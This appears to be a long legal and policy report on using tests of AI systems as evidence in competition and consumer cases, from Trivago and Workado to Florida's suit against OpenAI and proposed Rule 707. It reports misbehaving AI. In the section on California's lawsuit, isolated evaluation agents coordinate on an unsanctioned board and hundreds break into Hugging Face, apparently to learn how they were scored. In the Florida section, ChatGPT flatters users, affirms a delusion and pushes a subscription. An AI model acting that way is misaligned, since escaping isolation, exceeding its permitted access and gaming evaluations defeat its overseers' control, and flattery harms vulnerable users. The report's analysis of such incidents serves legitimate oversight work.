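The FTC claims that Amazon favours its own products over ones it knows to be better. Amazon's knowledge is central to this claim, which was still undecided in September 2026. An outside tester could perhaps show that the other products are better, but would need Amazon's own records to show that Amazon knew.

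In its complaint, the FTC takes a similar approach to advertising. It quotes internal documents in which Amazon staff call irrelevant advertisements "defects", and alleges that the company's founder, Jeff Bezos, told executives to accept more of them. An outsider could count irrelevant advertisements in the search results, but Amazon might blame a poor algorithm. If the FTC proves its allegation, Amazon will no longer be able to give that explanation. Because the allegation concerns advertising, it does not by itself prove that Amazon favoured its own brands.

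### A breach visible on the page

The Commission's second large case against Google Search needed far less measurement. The European Commission's *Commission fines Google €890 million for breaches of the Digital Markets Act* (2026) reports that it fined the company €460 million under the Act in this case on 23 July 2026. The €890 million includes a separate fine concerning the Google Play app store. MLex's *EU publishes text of Google sanction under self-preferencing rules* (2026) reported the release of the full text on 3 September.

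PPC Land's *Google faces cease and desist orders on nine services in EU search* describes the Commission's 153-page decision. For each of the nine services, the Commission asked whether it was distinct from the search engine, whether others offered something similar, and whether Google treated its own service more favourably. The services include flights, hotels, maps, sports results and browser games such as solitaire.

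The Commission could answer most of this from the features of the results page and from how Google obtained its content. For products, Google offered a preview page with prices, ratings and shipping costs, and a dedicated tab at the top of the results. No individual rival had an equivalent tab. For sports, Google mainly used data licensed from a particular group of suppliers, so the Commission did not regard the sports panel as the result of a search across all websites.

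Google argued that the Commission needed empirical evidence of what users expected from these features. The Commission replied that it could determine a service's purpose objectively, from what the service let people do. Google also objected that there was no evidence of harm, and the Commission answered that the law does not require any. The Commission therefore did not need the kind of traffic analysis that took up much of the Google Shopping judgment.

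The Commission also did not have to explain how the ranking algorithm worked, because the bigger boxes and extra tabs were enough evidence. According to *The High Stakes Behind the EU’s €890M Google DMA Fine* (Kirkwood, 2026), Google's latest compliance report describes a ranking that still uses machine learning with human feedback.

As evidence of negligence, the Commission pointed to the clear wording of the law, its repeated exchanges with Google and the company's submission of June 2024. In that submission, Google had suggested removing designs that people perceived as benefiting its separate services. The Commission concluded, without examining a model, that Google "could not have been unaware" of the breach.

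Google had 60 days to comply and said in July that it was considering an appeal. The courts could still reject the Commission's reading of "distinct" services. Findings like these can also help private claimants. Five days before the decision, a Stockholm court awarded damages to Klarna Technologies over harm to comparison shopping, according to PPC Land.

### The first cases about AI answers

The July decision does not cover AI Overviews or AI Mode, Google's AI-written answers. Google has proposed ways to apply the decision's principles to them, and the Commission says talks will continue. Britain's Fair Ranking rules, by contrast, expressly cover both.

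PPC Land argues that the Commission could reuse its reasoning for AI with little change. This seems right for anything that stands out on the page, such as a panel of Google's own shopping results inside an AI answer. But the Commission would first have to establish that the feature is a distinct service, and an answer compiled from pages across the web may count as ordinary search output. In a case about AI Overviews, a Frankfurt court has already taken a narrow view of what counts as a separate product.

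A preference in the wording of an AI answer would be harder to prove than an extra tab, which anyone can see, because the AI may recommend Google's hotel service in one conversation and a rival's in the next. The Commission would have to collect many answers to the same questions and compare how often, and how favourably, they mention each service. Its 2017 case is a precedent for collecting search results on a large scale, but not for judging whether a sentence is favourable.

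Turkey's Competition Board has moved faster. It opened a preliminary inquiry into both AI features in August 2026 and imposed interim measures on 8 October, according to Antitrust Intelligence's *Turkish Regulatory Pressure Mounts Over Google's AI Features* (2026). The measures require Google to offer news publishers fair terms and let them keep their content out of AI features without losing their place in ordinary search. The Board has since launched a full investigation, which also covers possible obstacles to competing chatbots.

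Most of these concerns are about contracts, traffic and the choice of publishers, so the Board could investigate them largely with documents and traffic data. Testing the model would be more useful if the Board suspected that the answers themselves favour publishers with licensing deals.

The French competition authority, the Autorité de la concurrence, has gone furthest in testing AI systems itself. For its *Opinion 26-A-05 of July 17, 2026* (2026), a study of the market for AI agents, it ran an experiment on two agents that give shopping advice. It examined how each agent handled the conversation, particularly how it referred to its sources. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic together held more than 84% of the global market for such agents in May 2026, so a pattern in which sources they cite could affect many sellers. But the experiment was meant to show how these services work, and an opinion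 does not find that any company has broken the law.

As of early December 2026, no known competition decision rests on an evaluation of a language model, and none rests on an interpretability finding.

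## Have tests of algorithms carried consumer protection cases?

In a consumer protection case, a court ruled against Trivago, a website that compares hotel prices, after experts for both sides examined its ranking algorithm. American regulators have since challenged several firms over what they claimed about their AI products or failed to check, but those cases ended in settlements. The much broader suits against AI developers began only in 2026.

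### The hotel offers that Trivago put first

Trivago told Australian television viewers that it made it easy to find "the ideal hotel for the best price". For each hotel, its website displayed one offer in large green type and several others in smaller grey type. Booking sites such as Expedia paid Trivago for each click on their offers and bid against each other on the amount. The Australian Competition and Consumer Commission (ACCC) sued in August 2018. It alleged, among other things, that Trivago misled users into thinking the green offer was the cheapest or had some other advantage.

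In the Federal Court of Australia case *Australian Competition and Consumer Commission v Trivago N.V* (2020), each side called a computer science expert, Bajanov for the ACCC and Parkes for Trivago. Both experts had material on the algorithm's source code and Trivago's data for four capital cities on three dates. They wrote a joint report on what they agreed about, then testified together in a closed courtroom to protect Trivago's secrets.

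They checked whether the green offer was the cheapest by comparing its price with the lowest price any booking site had submitted for the same hotel and dates. A cheaper offer existed in 66.8% of listings, though the difference was often tiny.

| How much more the green offer cost than the cheapest one | Share of listings |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 33.2% |
| Up to 1% | 29.9% |
| 1% to 5% | 16.2% |
| 5% to 10% | 9.4% |
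| More than 10% | 11.3% |

The 66.8% figure is therefore a poor measure of how much users overpaid, but the ACCC only had to show that the green offer was often not what it seemed.

The data also included offers that Trivago never displayed because the booking site had bid too little per click. Someone who collected Trivago's public pages would have missed them. The judge held that hiding these offers was enough by itself to make Trivago's cheapest-price advertising misleading, a charge Trivago had admitted.

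### Price or payment?

The experts disagreed most about what drove the ranking. Trivago's algorithm gave each offer a score and displayed the highest-scoring one in green. Bajanov trained a machine-learning model to predict which offers had won on the three dates, then measured how much each factor contributed to the model's predictions. Parkes changed the inputs to Trivago's own algorithm and measured how the winning offer changed.

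| Relative importance of | Bajanov's model of past winners | Parkes's changes to the inputs |
|---|---|---|
| The room price | 0.7% to 1.0% | 45.5% to 60.0% |
| The payment per click | 52.9% to 59.2% | 33.8% to 44.8% |
| Trivago's adjustment to that payment | 8.7% to 18.3% | 4.0% to 13.3% |

Parkes explained the gap by comparing the offers to apartments in his neighbourhood, which all rent for about the same amount. Someone who studied which ones find tenants might conclude that natural light matters and rent doesn't, even though an overpriced apartment would get no visitors. Similarly, most of the serious contenders on Trivago had similar prices, so the payment often decided between them.

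The judge did not choose between the two methods, because the experts had used them to answer different questions. The payment was a very significant factor even by Parkes's figures. Both experts also agreed that when a more expensive offer beat the cheapest one, the difference in payment explained the result better than any other factor. A regulator may not need to show which method is right if its conclusion holds under both sides' methods.

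The judge preferred the ACCC's expert on a different point. Trivago argued that a high bid signals a good offer, because a booking site will pay more for clicks that are likely to become bookings. Parkes had searched the live website on three days in 2019 and found 85 listings in which the green offer cost at least 1% more than the cheapest one displayed. The green offers were more likely than the cheapest ones to include extras such as free cancellation or breakfast, a statistically significant difference.

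Bajanov accepted Parkes's statistics but not the inference, because neither expert knew how booking sites decided what to bid. The judge agreed with Bajanov and added that Parkes had not worked out what the extras were worth and had left out the offers that Trivago hid. An economist called by Trivago made the same argument as Parkes from theory, but had no data on whether higher bids went with better offers, and the judge gave it very little weight.

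Trivago did not call any of its own staff as witnesses. Its documents described one input to the algorithm as a measure of the quality of a booking site's web page, but the judge would not accept that description without evidence from someone who knew how the input worked. A company that attributes a shopping assistant's bias to an innocent cause could have the same trouble if its engineers do not testify.

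Three judges of the Federal Court of Australia dismissed Trivago's appeal in *Trivago N.V. v Australian Competition and Consumer Commission* (2020). Trivago had argued that Bajanov's model was irrelevant because it looked only at outcomes. The judges said Trivago had given no cogent reason why a court could not infer how an algorithm works from its results. The ruling is encouraging for regulators who can only query a system, although the experts in this case had also seen how the algorithm worked and agreed on the main facts.

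The appeal judges also rejected the idea that the green offer was merely Trivago's opinion, because users of a search engine expect an objective ranking. That reasoning may apply less well to a chatbot that introduces a product as "my pick".

Analysis of the algorithm could not show what users thought the green offer meant, so the trial judge looked at the design of the page and heard an expert on consumer behaviour. He also used Trivago's figures, which showed that users clicked on a green offer in about 20 million sessions and saw the full list of deals in 4.7 million. An employee had written in an internal email that changing the layout of prices "has a significant impact on user behaviour".

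Trivago had added explanations that appeared when a user moved the cursor over certain parts of the page. They mentioned "compensation" from booking sites, but not how much it influenced the choice of offer, and the judge found them too opaque to correct the impression. In April 2022 the same judge set the penalty at A$44.7 million in the Federal Court of Australia's *Australian Competition and Consumer Commission v Trivago N.V. (No 2)* (2022). When the ACCC announced the penalty, it attributed the 66.8% figure to "Trivago's own data".

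### Claims with a number in them

The court had to work out what "best price" and a green typeface implied. But when a company advertises a specific accuracy rate, the regulator already knows what to measure and what result would disprove the claim.

Workado, an Arizona company, advertised a tool that it said could tell with 98.3% accuracy whether a person or an AI had written a text. The FTC alleged (*In the Matter of Workado, LLC*) that the company had neither built the underlying model nor tested it on the kind of text its customers submitted, which was mostly marketing copy. Students in Norway had created the model for an undergraduate thesis and trained it on research abstracts, half written by people and half by ChatGPT.

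The students had also tested the model and put the results online. On a mix of human and AI-written text from outside academia, its best accuracy was 74.5%. It recognised only 53.2% of the AI-written texts. The FTC later called 53% the "accuracy rate" in a press release, which is less precise than the description in its complaint.

The share of AI texts a model recognises can be much lower than its overall accuracy. Suppose a test contains 1,000 texts by AI and 1,000 by people. A model that recognises 532 of the AI texts and 958 of the human ones is right 1,490 times out of 2,000, or 74.5%. A coin toss would catch about 500 of the AI texts, nearly as many as the model, but it would also wrongly flag about 500 of the human texts, compared with 42 for the model. Workado's lawyers could have used this in its defence, but 74.5% is still well below the 98.3% it claimed.

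The FTC alleged that the claim was false, misleading or unsubstantiated when Workado made it, and the students' results showed that Workado had no good basis for it. The FTC therefore did not have to run its own test or establish the tool's true accuracy.

The FTC's settlement in *Workado, LLC, f/k/a Content at Scale AI* (2025) forbids the company to advertise the effectiveness of AI-content detectors without competent and reliable evidence. Workado must also keep that evidence and describe it on its website. The FTC approved the final order 3–0. CyberScoop notes that Workado did not formally acknowledge any wrongdoing.

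Texas challenged an accuracy claim by Pieces Technologies, which sells software that summarises patients' records for hospital staff. As Fox reports in *Texas AG settles with clinical genAI company*, Pieces told customers that its software produced fewer than one "severe" hallucination in every 100,000. A hallucination is a false statement that a model presents as fact. The state's attorney general alleged that such figures were "likely inaccurate", as Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising* reports. Pieces settled without paying any money. It maintained that its rate was accurate, according to The HIPAA Journal.

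Reviewers would have to check about 300,000 randomly chosen summaries and find no severe errors to support a claim that the severe error rate is below one in 100,000. If they check n summaries and find no severe errors, the 95% upper limit on the true rate is about 3/n.

Disproving the claim takes far fewer summaries. If it were true, 10,000 summaries would contain 0.1 severe errors on average, and the chance of finding three or more would be about 1 in 6,500, so finding three would be strong evidence against the company. The company's experts would probably argue about which errors count as severe, or whether the rate applies to each summary or to each statement within one.

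The settlement, which Holland & Knight (2024) describe as the first of its kind, addresses this problem. For five years, a company that wants to use such a figure must either explain how it defines and calculates the figure or hire an independent auditor.

### When the failure to test is part of the wrong

In 2023, the FTC brought a case against the pharmacy chain Rite Aid, which had used facial recognition to identify suspected shoplifters. The FTC alleged that employees followed, searched or publicly accused customers because of false matches. It also alleged that Rite Aid had not tested the system's accuracy before installing it, asked its suppliers whether they had, or tracked false matches afterwards. The FTC treated this as an unfair practice, and its case did not depend on an advertised accuracy figure. Rite Aid disputed the allegations but agreed not to use facial recognition for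 surveillance for five years.

A regulator can prove that a company failed to test its system without evaluating the system itself, by asking for the test results and questioning the people who should have produced them. It still has to show that consumers suffered substantial injury, and the FTC did this in its Rite Aid case by pointing to what had happened to customers in Rite Aid's shops. If a shopping assistant favoured one brand of batteries, the injury would be much harder to see, and the lack of a bias test would help the regulator's case less.

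Workado, Pieces and Rite Aid all settled, so no judge decided whether the regulators' evidence was good enough. The FTC needs only "reason to believe" that a company broke the law to issue a complaint, and a company may accept an order because fighting it would cost more. Settlements are a good guide to what regulators think they can prove. Trivago is better evidence of what a court will accept, because each side's expert attacked the other's work before a judge ruled.

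### What Florida has collected against OpenAI

Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 1 June 2026. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) alleges that they deceived consumers about ChatGPT's safety and reliability, released it without adequate testing and designed it to keep people talking. Most of its evidence comes from published studies, news reports and other lawsuits. These are still allegations, and Florida would need documents and witnesses to prove many of them.

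Some of Florida's evidence comes from outside tests. Researchers at the Center for Countering Digital Hate posed as teenagers and found that ChatGPT typically gave a brief warning about risky behaviour before providing detailed plans for it. This test is directly relevant because it evaluated the behaviour of the product in dispute. Florida also cites an international study in which AI assistants misrepresented the news about 45% of the time, and another in which, 90% of the time, chatbots supported a depressed teenager's plan to stay in her room for a month. Both studies covered several chatbots, so a court would want the figures for ChatGPT alone, and for the versions that Floridians used.

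Florida cites a Washington Post analysis of 47,000 conversations to show that ChatGPT flatters its users. In that analysis, ChatGPT told users "yes" about ten times as often as "no". This is weak evidence of flattery, because "yes" is the right answer to many ordinary questions. A paired test would be more informative. A tester could give ChatGPT the same bad business plan twice, once as the user's own and once as a stranger's, and check whether it responds more favorably to the first.

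Florida relies heavily on chat records. Some come from the lawsuit over Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide after long conversations in which, the state alleges, ChatGPT encouraged and helped him. Because these conversations are real, OpenAI can hardly object that nobody talks to ChatGPT this way, as it could with invented prompts. But they came to light because of the harm that followed, so they don't show how often ChatGPT responds like this. They also don't show by themselves what someone would have done without ChatGPT.

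ChatGPT persuaded Allan Brooks that he had made a mathematical breakthrough. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, found from the records of his chats that ChatGPT agreed with Brooks in 86% of its messages and flattered him in 91%. ChatGPT also told Brooks that he needed a paid subscription to continue his work, and he bought one. This is the closest link between flattery and revenue in Florida's case, but it concerns only one customer.

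Florida makes less convincing use of the end of that conversation. The state emphasises that ChatGPT replied, "You're right to say that", when Brooks told it that it was dangerous. But Florida also argues that ChatGPT affirms whatever people tell it. If so, its agreement with Brooks proves very little.

The internal warnings could be more damaging. Florida alleges that OpenAI moved up the release of GPT-4o, an earlier ChatGPT model, to beat Google by a day, and cut months of safety testing to one week. It also alleges that Altman personally overruled staff who wanted more time. The press quoted one employee as saying, "We basically failed at the process." If Florida can prove this, it will have strong evidence for its charge that OpenAI falsely claimed to test its products adequately, whatever a new test of the model finds.

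The warnings could also affect the penalty. Florida can seek up to $10,000 for each wilful violation, and a violation is wilful if the company knew or should have known that its conduct was unfair or deceptive. To show knowledge, the state cites OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4, in which the company warned that the model might give advice on committing crimes. OpenAI could reply that it disclosed the danger, which is a reasonable answer to a charge of concealment, but few people who saw its advertisements would have read the report. Florida's use of the report also means that a developer who publishes frank test results may be supplying evidence to a future opponent.

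### An intrusion and some public warnings

California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over an incident that outsiders had already investigated. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. METR, an independent evaluator, reported in August that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. According to the Los Angeles Times, California alleges that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards.

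METR's findings are good evidence of what the agents did. METR also concluded that the agents' main motive seemed to be learning how the evaluation was scored. But whether OpenAI should have foreseen the attack depends on what its staff knew before July. Earlier test results, warnings and design decisions would be better evidence of that than the agents' reasoning during the attack.

Four days before California sued, Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division under California's laws against unfair business practices. They asked a court in San Francisco to block further development of the most advanced models. Claims Journal reports that the nonprofits cite company leaders' warnings that the technology could threaten humanity.

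Public statements like these are easy to prove and awkward for the leaders who made them. They show that the leaders recognised a danger, but predictions about future systems are weak evidence that a current product has injured consumers.

### What the CMA might test in an AI agent

Britain's CMA has tried to influence one AI product before any dispute arises. Meta launched Muse, a personal AI agent that can carry out tasks for its user, in the UK on 24 November 2026. The CMA (2026) published a statement the same day on how consumer law applies to Muse. Earlier in the year, it had issued guidance explaining that the usual consumer protection rules cover AI agents.

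The CMA expects the way a company presents an agent to match how the agent works. Users should learn about its risks and limitations when they sign up, and get the right information at the right time as they use it. They should find it easy to control what the agent can access and how much it does on its own. The terms and conditions must be consistent with the marketing, and shouldn't contain surprises about who is responsible when something goes wrong.

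A regulator could turn several of these expectations into behavioural evaluations. If a company promises that its agent will always ask before spending money, a tester could switch on the approval setting, give the agent 600 varied shopping tasks and count the purchases it makes without asking. One unapproved purchase would disprove the promise. If there were none, the 95% upper confidence limit on the failure rate would be about 0.5%, provided the tasks were independent and resembled real ones. The tester could then change the setting and check that the agent's behaviour changes as the screen described.

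Meta changed its terms after discussions with the CMA, which plans to review closely how Muse is presented and how it works. The CMA and its partner regulators have also set up a form where people can describe their experiences with AI agents. Testers could use the responses to decide which tasks to try, but not to measure how often agents fail, because people with a problem are more likely to write in.

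### Why manipulation is harder to prove

An agent that buys something without permission plainly breaks its maker's promise, but manipulation rarely has such a clear standard. No company advertises a maximum level of emotional pressure, so the regulator has to convince a court that a product went beyond ordinary persuasion or friendliness. Flattery is difficult to judge because the same warm reply could comfort one user and draw another deeper into a delusion.

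The regulator may also need evidence about people. Whether Workado's tool labels a text correctly doesn't depend on who reads the result, but whether a chatbot's reply impairs someone's decision depends on that person and what they would have done otherwise. De Freitas and colleagues' study of companion apps therefore randomly assigned people to manipulative or neutral replies. A similar experiment on ChatGPT would give some users a less flattering version and compare how long each group stayed, what they bought and whether they were later glad they had. OpenAI is in the best position to run that experiment on its real users, so a regulator should ask whether it already has.

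Florida has made its case harder to prove by alleging that OpenAI designed ChatGPT's flattery to prolong conversations, gather training data and sell subscriptions. Tests could show that ChatGPT flatters people and suggests ways to continue the conversation, but a developer could produce the same behaviour by accident if it rewarded the model for answers that users liked. Records of what OpenAI rewarded, and of what its staff measured when they compared versions of the model, would help show whether the behaviour was deliberate.

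OpenAI has admitted that GPT-4o "skewed toward responses that were overly supportive but disingenuous". The admission is good evidence that the behaviour was real and that OpenAI knew about it by April 2025. It does not show that anyone wanted the behaviour, although a later decision to leave it in place would count heavily against the company. Florida could win an unfairness claim without proving a purpose, but it would have to prove that the flattery caused substantial injury.

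A regulator can sometimes avoid these difficulties by looking for a promise that the manipulation contradicts. The ACCC did something similar when it accused Trivago of leading users to believe its comparison was impartial. Justice Moshinsky upheld that charge only for the period up to 2 July 2018, when the television advertisements ended. The payments still influenced the ranking after that date, but the ACCC could no longer prove Trivago was giving people the same overall impression. A paired test could supply much of the proof if the marketplace advertises its battery assistant as impartial, but without a promise the regulator has to prove the manipulation itself.

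## Would a model evaluation meet the rules of evidence?

Suppose the marketplace advertised its battery assistant as impartial, and a regulator's paired test suggests that the assistant favours the house brand. In an American court, a judge first decides whether the test is admissible, meaning whether the court may consider it. If the judge admits it, the judge or jury decides how much weight it deserves, and then whether all the evidence together meets the standard of proof. In most US civil cases, that standard requires each element of the claim to be more likely true than not.

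A test can do well on one of these questions and badly on another. A careful test of 20 prompts might be admissible but persuade nobody. A test of 20,000 prompts might establish that the assistant is biased, but the regulator could still lose a monopolization case because it did not prove that rivals lost access to customers.

A 95% confidence interval covers the uncertainty from sampling but not the risk that the expert asked the wrong questions, so it does not mean that the regulator has proved its case with 95% certainty. Statistical significance is not a legal threshold either. In *Matrixx*, a 2011 securities case, the Supreme Court held that reports of a cold remedy's side effects could matter to investors without being statistically significant.

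### A record of the answer, or proof of something else

Most writing on AI evidence concerns using a model's output to prove some other fact, such as using a facial recognition match to show who entered a shop. The match is only as reliable as the system that produced it. In the battery case, however, the recommendation is itself the conduct in dispute. The regulator offers it to show what the assistant told shoppers, so the court can consider it even if the assistant is unreliable.

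The regulator must show that its record of a model's answer is genuine. Under Rule 901 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, testimony from a witness who knows the item can be enough, as Williams (2026) explains in *Rethinking Federal Rule of Evidence 707*. A paralegal who typed the question and saved the answer would qualify. The regulator needs an expert to draw a conclusion from 1,000 such answers.

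Alexa's explanation of why it had no filter for American goods is easy to admit as proof of what Alexa told a user. But a lawyer who offered it as proof of Amazon's motive would have to show that Alexa is a reliable source on that subject. The law firm DLA Piper warns in *Legal red teaming, one year in* (2025) that models can hallucinate their explanations of how they reached an output.

One study can also contain both kinds of evidence. In DarkBench, Kran and colleagues had three models grade the chatbots' answers. The answers are conduct, but the grades are AI output offered as proof that the answers were biased. An expert who relied on the grades would have to show that they were accurate, for example by comparing a sample with human raters' grades.

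### What Rule 702 requires

Rule 702 governs expert testimony in US federal courts. The witness must be qualified, and the testimony must meet four conditions:

- specialized knowledge will help the judge or jury understand the evidence or decide a fact
- the testimony rests on sufficient facts or data
- it comes from reliable principles and methods
- the opinion reflects a reliable application of those methods to the case.

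A paired test of the assistant should meet the first condition easily, because nobody can spot a 58% preference just by reading the answers. Whether the data are sufficient depends on how many question templates the expert wrote and whether the expert tested the version that shoppers used.

The last condition is the easiest one for a good test to fail. The test shows that the brand name changes the assistant's recommendation. An expert who concluded from this that the company designed the assistant that way would be going beyond the method, and a judge could well exclude that conclusion while admitting the measurements.

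An interpretability finding may not meet even the first condition. If the dispute is only about whether the assistant is impartial, a judge may see a study of its activations as an expensive distraction. The study is more helpful when the company blames the bias on an innocent cause, but the expert still has to show that the signal represents ownership and not popularity.

A 2023 amendment made the judge's task stricter. The party offering the expert must now show the judge that the testimony more likely than not meets all four conditions, though the judge does not have to think the expert's conclusion is right. In *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*, Judge Jesse Furman (2026), who chairs this federal judicial committee, recounts that it wrote the standard into the rule because many courts had treated gaps in an expert's data or reasoning as questions of weight for the jury.

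The amendment also changed the last condition. It used to require that the expert had applied the methods reliably, and it now requires that the expert's opinion reflect a reliable application of them. The new wording is aimed at experts who use a sound method and then overstate the results.

### The Daubert factors

Federal judges usually start from *Daubert*, a 1993 Supreme Court decision, when they decide whether a method is reliable. It listed five factors: whether the method can be tested and has been, whether it has been peer reviewed, its error rate, whether standards control its use, and whether the relevant scientists accept it. Judges may also consider other factors, and a method doesn't have to do well on all five.

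Some states still use the older *Frye* test, which requires only that a method be generally accepted in its field. This matters for suits by state attorneys general. California's courts apply a version of it to new scientific techniques, while Florida's moved to *Daubert* in 2019.

Federal judges can consult the *Reference Manual on Scientific Evidence*, whose fourth edition has a chapter on AI. In that chapter, *Reference Guide on Artificial Intelligence*, Baker and Hobart (2025) go through the *Daubert* factors and say they knew of no court that had applied those factors to AI. They mostly have in mind AI output used as evidence, so some of their advice needs adapting to a case in which the AI is the product at issue.

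**Testing.** Baker and Hobart tell judges to ask which component is being examined and what baseline will show whether a result is accurate. A diagnostic tool has a good baseline, because a tumour is either there or not, but a tool that predicts whether someone will commit another crime lacks one. The paired test has an unusually clear baseline in the 50% split expected from an unbiased assistant, though a test for manipulation has no such number.

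An interpretability claim can be just as testable if the expert commits to a prediction, for example that suppressing a certain signal will bring the house brand back to 50%. A claim that a signal "represents commercial loyalty" is much weaker until someone says what would disprove it.

**Error rate.** For the paired test, the important error is reporting a preference that does not exist. An expert who uses a 95% interval will say that this happens 5% of the time. But in the earlier example, clustering produced a design effect of 2.9. If the expert ignored it, the true spread of results would be about 1.7 times (√2.9) what the expert assumed, and the error rate would be about 25%. A judge applying the amended rule should exclude that analysis, or at least make the expert redo it, before a jury hears the result.

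The expert can also run the whole procedure on 100 pairs of brands that the platform does not own. If the model shows an equally strong preference in 20 of those pairs, ownership is a poor explanation for its preference for the house brand.

Interpretability methods rarely have a known error rate for the question a court is asking. Researchers could estimate one by training a brand preference into some copies of a model and leaving others unchanged. If the method wrongly flagged 3 of 20 unchanged copies, the estimated false positive rate would be 15%, but with so few copies the 95% confidence interval would be about 3% to 38%. A planted preference may also be easier to find than one the model picked up from the web.

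**Standards.** Baker and Hobart note that standards for operating AI systems are voluntary. No official protocol exists for testing a shopping assistant for self-preferencing, but random assignment, planned sample sizes and corrections for clustering are standard statistical methods. An expert can specify them before the test and show that she followed them. An interpretability researcher has to choose which layer of the model to study, how many features to look for and how strongly to suppress them. Researchers agree less on how to make these choices, and an opposing expert will ask whether different ones would have changed the result.

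Baker and Hobart find it hard to imagine a credible peer review of an AI system without the algorithm, its weights and its data. They cite a Stanford program that looked for tuberculosis in chest X-rays and outperformed doctors. Outside reviewers discovered that it gave higher scores to images from portable X-ray machines, which hospitals use on patients who are more likely to be ill. The program was partly detecting the type of machine.

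That example is a reason to examine how a model reaches its answers. But few outsiders can review an interpretability finding about a company's private model. A reviewer of a paired test needs only the questions, the answers and the analysis, which can go in an appendix to the expert's report.

**Acceptance.** Paired tests have a long record outside AI. For decades, American fair-housing groups have sent pairs of testers, alike except for race, to ask about the same apartment. Interpretability is an established research field, but Baker and Hobart distinguish acceptance of a field from acceptance of a specific application. None of the methods Lee and colleagues graded met all their conditions.

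A court would probably admit a careful behavioural evaluation. An interpretability finding has a reasonable chance of being admitted if the expert changed something inside the model and measured a change in its recommendations, because the judge can then treat it as an experiment. A court should probably exclude a labelled diagram of the model's features if no such experiment supports it.

Under Rule 403, a judge can exclude even reliable evidence if the danger of confusing or misleading the jury substantially outweighs its value as proof. Baker and Hobart worry that disputes over AI will become a "trial within a trial" and that jurors will defer to anything that looks like science. A regulator can expect a Rule 403 objection if its expert has named a feature "greed", because the name could mislead jurors.

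They also doubt that one leading case will settle the matter for AI, as one did for DNA analysis, because AI applications differ in purpose, data and method. Something similar is probably true of evaluations. If a court admits a test of one assistant, the ruling will help the next regulator, but that regulator will still have to defend its own questions and sample.

### Proposed Rule 707

Rule 702 applies to experts, which leaves a gap if a party offers AI output through a witness who only ran the system. Proposed Rule 707 would fill that gap. The version the committee published in August 2025 covered "machine-generated evidence" that would count as expert testimony if it came from a person. A court could admit this evidence without an expert only if it met Rule 702's four conditions. The committee voted 8–1 to publish the proposal, with the Justice Department dissenting, according to Proskauer's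 *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*.

The public comments were mixed, and in May 2026 the committee redrafted the rule. The new draft covers "artificial intelligence" and requires advance notice to the other side. It normally requires an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the evidence, but lets a court rely on other proof in exceptional circumstances. The committee decided to hear from technical and legal experts at its autumn meeting before proposing the draft for a new round of comment.

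*Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee*, from the corporate-defence group LCJ, describes an October symposium on whether the rule is needed. The American Bar Association calls the rule redundant, according to LexVisio's *Federal Rules Committee Still Reviewing AI Expert Witnesses* (2026). In a letter quoted in Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes*, Berkeley law professor Andrea Roth responded to the fear that the rule would let in AI evidence without an expert, writing that "the status quo already allows this".

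Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated in May that no version of the rule could take effect for at least three years. By early November, Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* described officials as "inching toward mothballing" the project.

The delay should make little difference to a regulator testing an assistant. The saved recommendations are a record of conduct, and the regulator will almost always have an expert interpret them. Rule 702 already covers that expert's testimony. The draft would matter most if someone offered a model's grades without an expert.

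The committee's draft note is still a useful checklist. It tells judges to ask whether anyone has validated the system in similar circumstances, what records it keeps, whether others can reproduce the output, and whether independent evaluators have access. Under the note, a court should usually find the output unreliable if nobody can explain how the system produced it, though validation studies showing a low error rate can overcome this problem. Nobody can explain how a language model that grades answers for manipulation reaches its results, so an expert who uses one should present such studies.

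Williams would go further and make transparency and detailed records separate requirements for admission. A tester who saves every prompt, answer, date and version will be ready for either rule.

### Why an agency can use what a jury might never hear

American rules of evidence exclude so much evidence partly because lay jurors may give a technical claim more weight than it deserves. Agencies employ economists and engineers, give written reasons, and answer to a court that can read the whole file. If a result is weak, they can also order another test, which a jury cannot do.

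| Who decides | What they may consider | What they must find |
|---|---|---|
| A US federal jury | What the judge admits under the Federal Rules | Each element is more likely true than not |
| The FTC, in its own administrative proceedings | Relevant, material and reliable evidence, including reliable hearsay | The same, and an appeal court then asks whether substantial evidence supports the findings |
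| The European Commission | In principle any lawfully obtained evidence | An infringement, with any real doubt counting in the company's favour |
| Britain's CMA, in a competition case | Any relevant evidence | An infringement on the balance of probabilities |

The FTC has this freedom only in its own proceedings. It sued Amazon in federal court, where Rule 702 applies. A judge hearing such a case without a jury, as happens in suits for an injunction, can be more relaxed about admitting a doubtful test and then give it little weight.

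EU competition procedure follows the principle of free assessment of evidence. The Commission and the courts assess how credible a piece of evidence is, and there is no separate hearing on whether to exclude it. The safeguard is the company's right to appeal. Under a test from the Court of Justice's 2005 judgment in *Tetra Laval*, judges then check whether the evidence is factually accurate, reliable and consistent, whether it includes all the relevant data, and whether it can support the Commission's conclusions.

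These criteria overlap with much of *Daubert*, but judges apply them to a decision the Commission has already made, and they consider the evidence as a whole. An interpretability finding too weak to reach an American jury could therefore support a Commission decision alongside emails and a paired test. If the finding were the only proof of an essential point, and the method found a different feature each time someone ran it, the Commission would have trouble showing that the finding was reliable and consistent.

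A behavioural evaluation that tests only part of the conduct, as Google's ablation experiment did, could also fail the requirement to include all the relevant data.

British civil courts apply a single standard of proof, the balance of probabilities, which is essentially the same as the American "more likely than not". Hearsay is generally admissible, and the court decides how much weight to give it. A court can limit expert evidence to what it reasonably needs, and the Supreme Court has held that an expert must draw on a reliable body of knowledge, but there is no fixed list of factors like *Daubert*'s. In a competition case, the company can appeal to the Competition Appeal Tribunal, which can examine the merits for itself and usually includes an economist or another specialist. The tribunal could hear both sides' experts explain a study of a model's activations and still decide that the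 study adds nothing to the case.

### The company's own test results

A regulator may not need its own evaluation if the company has already run one. Many developers publish a system card, which describes a model's tests and known risks, but keep far more results private.

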